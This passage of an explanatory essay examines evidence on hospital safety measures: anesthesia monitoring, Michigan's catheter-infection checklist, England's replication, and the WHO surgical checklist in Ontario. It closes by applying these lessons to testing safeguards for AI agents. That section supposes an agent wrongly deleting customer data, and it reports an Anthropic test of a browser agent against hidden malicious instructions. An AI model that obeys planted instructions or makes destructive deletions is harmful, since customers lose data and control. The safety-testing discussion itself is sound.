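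Nobody has shown how much each device contributed. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded that pulse oximeters detect dangerous drops in blood oxygen, but it found no evidence that they improve the outcome of anesthesia. The trials could hardly have shown a reduction in deaths, though. If one patient in 13,000 dies from an anesthesia error, a trial would need about 600,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a device had halved the rate. *Anesthesia Safety*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, accepts that anesthesiologists cannot hope for scientific proof that each safety measure pays for itself.

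### Catheter infections in Michigan

The Michigan project dealt with a much more common harm. Doctors in intensive care often put a catheter into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites estimates of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths.

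Starting in 2004, 103 units, most of them in Michigan, tried to make sure that doctors followed five existing recommendations:

- wash their hands
- cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers
- clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- remove catheters that patients no longer need

Each unit put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. The teams learned the number of infections among their patients every month and the infection rate every quarter.

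| | Before | 0–3 months after | 16–18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that supplied data | 55 | 96 | 70 |
| Median infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Rate relative to baseline, from a statistical model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The last row is the best summary, showing a 66 percent reduction (95 percent confidence interval, 50 to 77). The better-known median of zero does not mean that the infections disappeared. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in a quarter. If its rate fell by two-thirds, from 2.7 to 0.9 per 1,000, it would average about one infection every two quarters and would have none in 63 percent of quarters by chance. More than half the units would then report zero, so the median would be zero.

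The project had no control group, because every team wanted to take part and choose when to start. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no baseline data. Pronovost and colleagues gave three reasons for thinking the project had caused the decline: units started at different times, the rate kept falling for 18 months, and infections did not fall as much outside Michigan. The result was also similar in the 53 units with complete data. The project therefore probably reduced infections, though the size of the reduction is less certain.

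The counting was better than in most safety projects because hospital infection-control specialists, who did not work for the intensive care units, applied a definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, that definition requires a positive laboratory test, so a unit that sent fewer samples to the laboratory could have reported fewer infections.

It is also hard to tell which part of the project worked. The researchers did not observe whether doctors followed the recommendations, and the units were also running other safety programs, including one to improve communication. The number of catheter-days hardly changed in the units for which the researchers reported it, which suggests that removing unnecessary catheters contributed little. Supplies may have mattered more. At the start, only 19 percent of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. Six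 weeks after the project team wrote to the chief executives, 64 percent stocked it on their catheter carts.

Pronovost conceded that greater attention to infections, rather than the particular steps, might explain the result, according to American Medical News (2007). The French guidelines *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* cite two studies in which infections fell after intensive care units joined a surveillance network. Neither study randomly assigned units to join, so the units may have joined just as they were starting other improvements.

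*The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* describes a 2011 reanalysis of the Michigan project by Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues. They saw the project as a complex social intervention that depended on its setting, and rejected the popular story that a "simple checklist" had succeeded. Another hospital could therefore copy the checklist and leave out what had made the project work.

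### England tries to match Michigan

England tested whether the project would work there with a program called Matching Michigan, which ran in its intensive care units from 2009 to 2011. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60 percent, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but units varied widely in how they detected and reported infections.

*Explaining Matching Michigan* examined 17 of the participating units. Eleven of them responded to the program mainly or only by setting up a new system for collecting data. The recommended practices were already common, and hand washing was consistently good. Infections may have fallen because counting them made staff more careful, because the rate was already falling, or because units changed how they recorded infections. The program is therefore weak evidence that the Michigan method caused the English decline.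 It was still useful, because doctors and officials went on to build a standardized national surveillance system.

### The surgical checklist

In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported the results of a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams at eight hospitals around the world stopped at set points to confirm, for example, the patient's identity and the site of the operation. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 percent. WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's health service launched a national program within weeks.

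A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals from July 2010 to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals introduced the checklist.

| | Haynes: before | Haynes: after | Ontario: before | Ontario: after |
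|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.80 to 1.03), so the checklist almost certainly did not halve deaths there, but it may have saved some lives. If the small drop in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

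Poor use of the checklist is one possible explanation. Ontario hospitals reported using it in at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but teams could tick the boxes without having the conversations it calls for. Leape doubted these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 percent of operations, and deaths fell only among patients in those operations. But teams probably skip checklists most often in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

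Ontario also did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special program to introduce the checklist. Apart from the original trial, the studies that found large benefits either combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much longer checklist that covered the whole hospital stay.

The first results may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. Staff at the eight hospitals may have performed better because they knew researchers were watching (the Hawthorne effect). Hospitals with good results are also more likely to publish them. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, so the checklist would have looked like a success if only the six had published.

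Critics writing for Longwoods, a Canadian health care publisher, objected to the Ontario study's method and feared that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist. One of these critics had helped introduce the checklist across Canada. The study did use administrative data, which are a weak source for complications but a good one for deaths. Urbach and colleagues also pointed out that surgical results tend to improve over time, which should have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

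The two projects also measured different things. Michigan's teams received regular counts of infections, while Ontario's hospitals had to publish how often they completed the checklist. A surgical team in Ontario could reach 100 percent completion without knowing whether fewer of its patients were dying.

### Did hospitals become safer overall?

National figures do not show whether these projects reduced harm overall. Christopher Landrigan's North Carolina study, one of the sources for the estimate of a quarter of a million deaths, tracked harm at ten hospitals from 2002 to 2007. He and his colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that the rate had not changed significantly. They estimated that it fell by 1 percent a year, with a confidence interval from a 6 percent decline to a 4 percent increase. Compounded over five years, that interval runs from a 27 percent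 fall to a 22 percent rise.

The HHS Inspector General's two national reviews also show little change. They found that 27 percent of Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018. The Inspector General warns against comparing the two rates directly, because both the review methods and the Medicare population had changed. Even with identical methods, chance could explain a two-percentage-point difference between samples of roughly 800 patients.

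A 2022 JAMA study led by Noel Eldridge of AHRQ reported large declines in patient harm. It covered 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals and counted 21 specific kinds of harm, such as infections, falls and injuries from certain drugs.

| Reason for hospital stay | Adverse events per 1,000 discharges, 2010 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | Down 36% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | Down 31% |
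| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | Down 39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | Down 36% |

For all other conditions, the unadjusted rate was 70 in both 2012 and 2019.

These results are compatible. Landrigan and the Inspector General looked for any kind of harm, while Eldridge looked for a fixed list that included many of the harms hospitals were trying hardest to prevent. Suppose the listed harms make up a quarter of all harm and fall by 36 percent, while the rest stays the same. Total harm then falls by 9 percent, which would lower a national rate of 27 percent to about 24.6 percent. A review of 800 patients could easily miss a change that small. The periods also differ, since Landrigan's data end three years before Eldridge's begin.

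Hospitals probably reduced some harms they had defined and targeted, and made much less progress on the rest. A review that used triggers still found adverse events in 23.6 percent of Massachusetts admissions in 2018. All of these figures predate the pandemic. In September 2025, the latest national rate cited by HHS OIG was still from October 2018.

### What the successes had in common

The Michigan project had four features that most hospital safety work lacks.

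| | Harm | Denominator | Remedy | Who received the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia | Mostly deaths and severe injuries soon after a specific procedure | Anesthetics | Monitors and guidelines aimed at known hazards | Anesthesiologists, who were often also the researchers |
| Michigan | One infection with a standard definition | Catheter-days | Five practices that earlier research supported | The teams that inserted the catheters |
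| Ontario checklist | Deaths and many kinds of complication | Operations | A checklist with promising results at eight hospitals | The public, who saw how often hospitals used the checklist |
| Hospital harm overall | Any injury from care | Admissions or patient-days | No single remedy | Often nobody, because hospitals miss much of the harm |

A narrow definition and a denominator make a rate easier to trust, but they prevent injuries only if somebody has a remedy and the authority to use it. Pronovost and colleagues noted that they could measure infections only because Congress had paid for a national monitoring system and hospitals already employed specialists to count them. Most other kinds of harm had no comparable system or staff.

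Two successes cannot prove that these conditions are necessary or sufficient. Anesthesia became safer even though researchers disagreed about which deaths to count and could not prove that individual devices saved lives. Matching Michigan nominally met all four conditions, but infections were already falling, and it is unclear whether the program made them fall faster.

Researchers could separate the effect of measurement from that of the remedy by randomly assigning intensive care units to four groups. One group would receive its infection rates, another the new supplies and practices, a third both and a fourth neither, while specialists counted infections in all four. Michigan introduced the feedback and the remedy together, so its results cannot show whether feedback would have reduced infections much without the chlorhexidine.

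### Testing a fix on AI agents

A company that runs AI agents could meet most of these conditions more easily than a hospital could. It could track a narrow harm, such as permanent loss of customer data, and test a remedy with random assignment, which was not feasible in Michigan.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one of every 10,000 tasks, and a company wants to test whether a confirmation rule halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a drop, it would need about 470,000 tasks with the rule and another 470,000 without it. A company with a million tasks a day could collect these in a day, whereas an equivalent anesthesia trial would need more patients than most countries could enroll in a year. Because tasks from one customer resemble each other, the company should assign whole customers to one group or the other, which would make the trial longer. It should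 also check with customers later for delayed losses.

If the rule works, the developer can give it to every copy of the agent at once, whereas the Michigan project had to persuade 103 units separately. But the developer does not control how much access each customer gives the agent. A customer that gives it too much needs its own figures to see the problem, just as the Michigan teams needed theirs.

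Frequent model changes are the main difficulty. The Michigan researchers followed infections for 18 months, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. If it introduces a new model and a new safeguard together, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. In this hypothetical example, the figures are harmful deletions per 100,000 tasks:

| | Without confirmation rule | With confirmation rule |
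|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 2 |
| New model | 4 | 1 |

A company that measured only the old model without the rule and the new model with it would see a 90 percent reduction in deletions, and might wrongly credit the rule with all of it. The new model alone would have prevented 6 of the 10 deletions per 100,000 tasks. The rule prevents another 3 with the new model, compared with 8 with the old one. To find this out, the company would have to test both models with and without the rule, on similar tasks during the same weeks.

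Anesthesiologists took on sicker patients as their methods improved. Users may likewise give riskier work to a safer agent, which could hide the improvement.

Some published figures come close to a proper comparison. In August 2025, Anthropic tested a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against hidden malicious instructions. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. The test measured a fix under similar conditions, but Anthropic designed the attacks itself, and the test did not measure harm to customers. OpenAI's self-harm tests and the Texas A&M reruns, both described earlier, compare models, but only in staged cases.

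None of these is a rate of harm in ordinary use, measured the same way before and after a fix. Waymo probably has the best data for such a comparison, but its published results compare its cars with human drivers, not one version of its software with the next.
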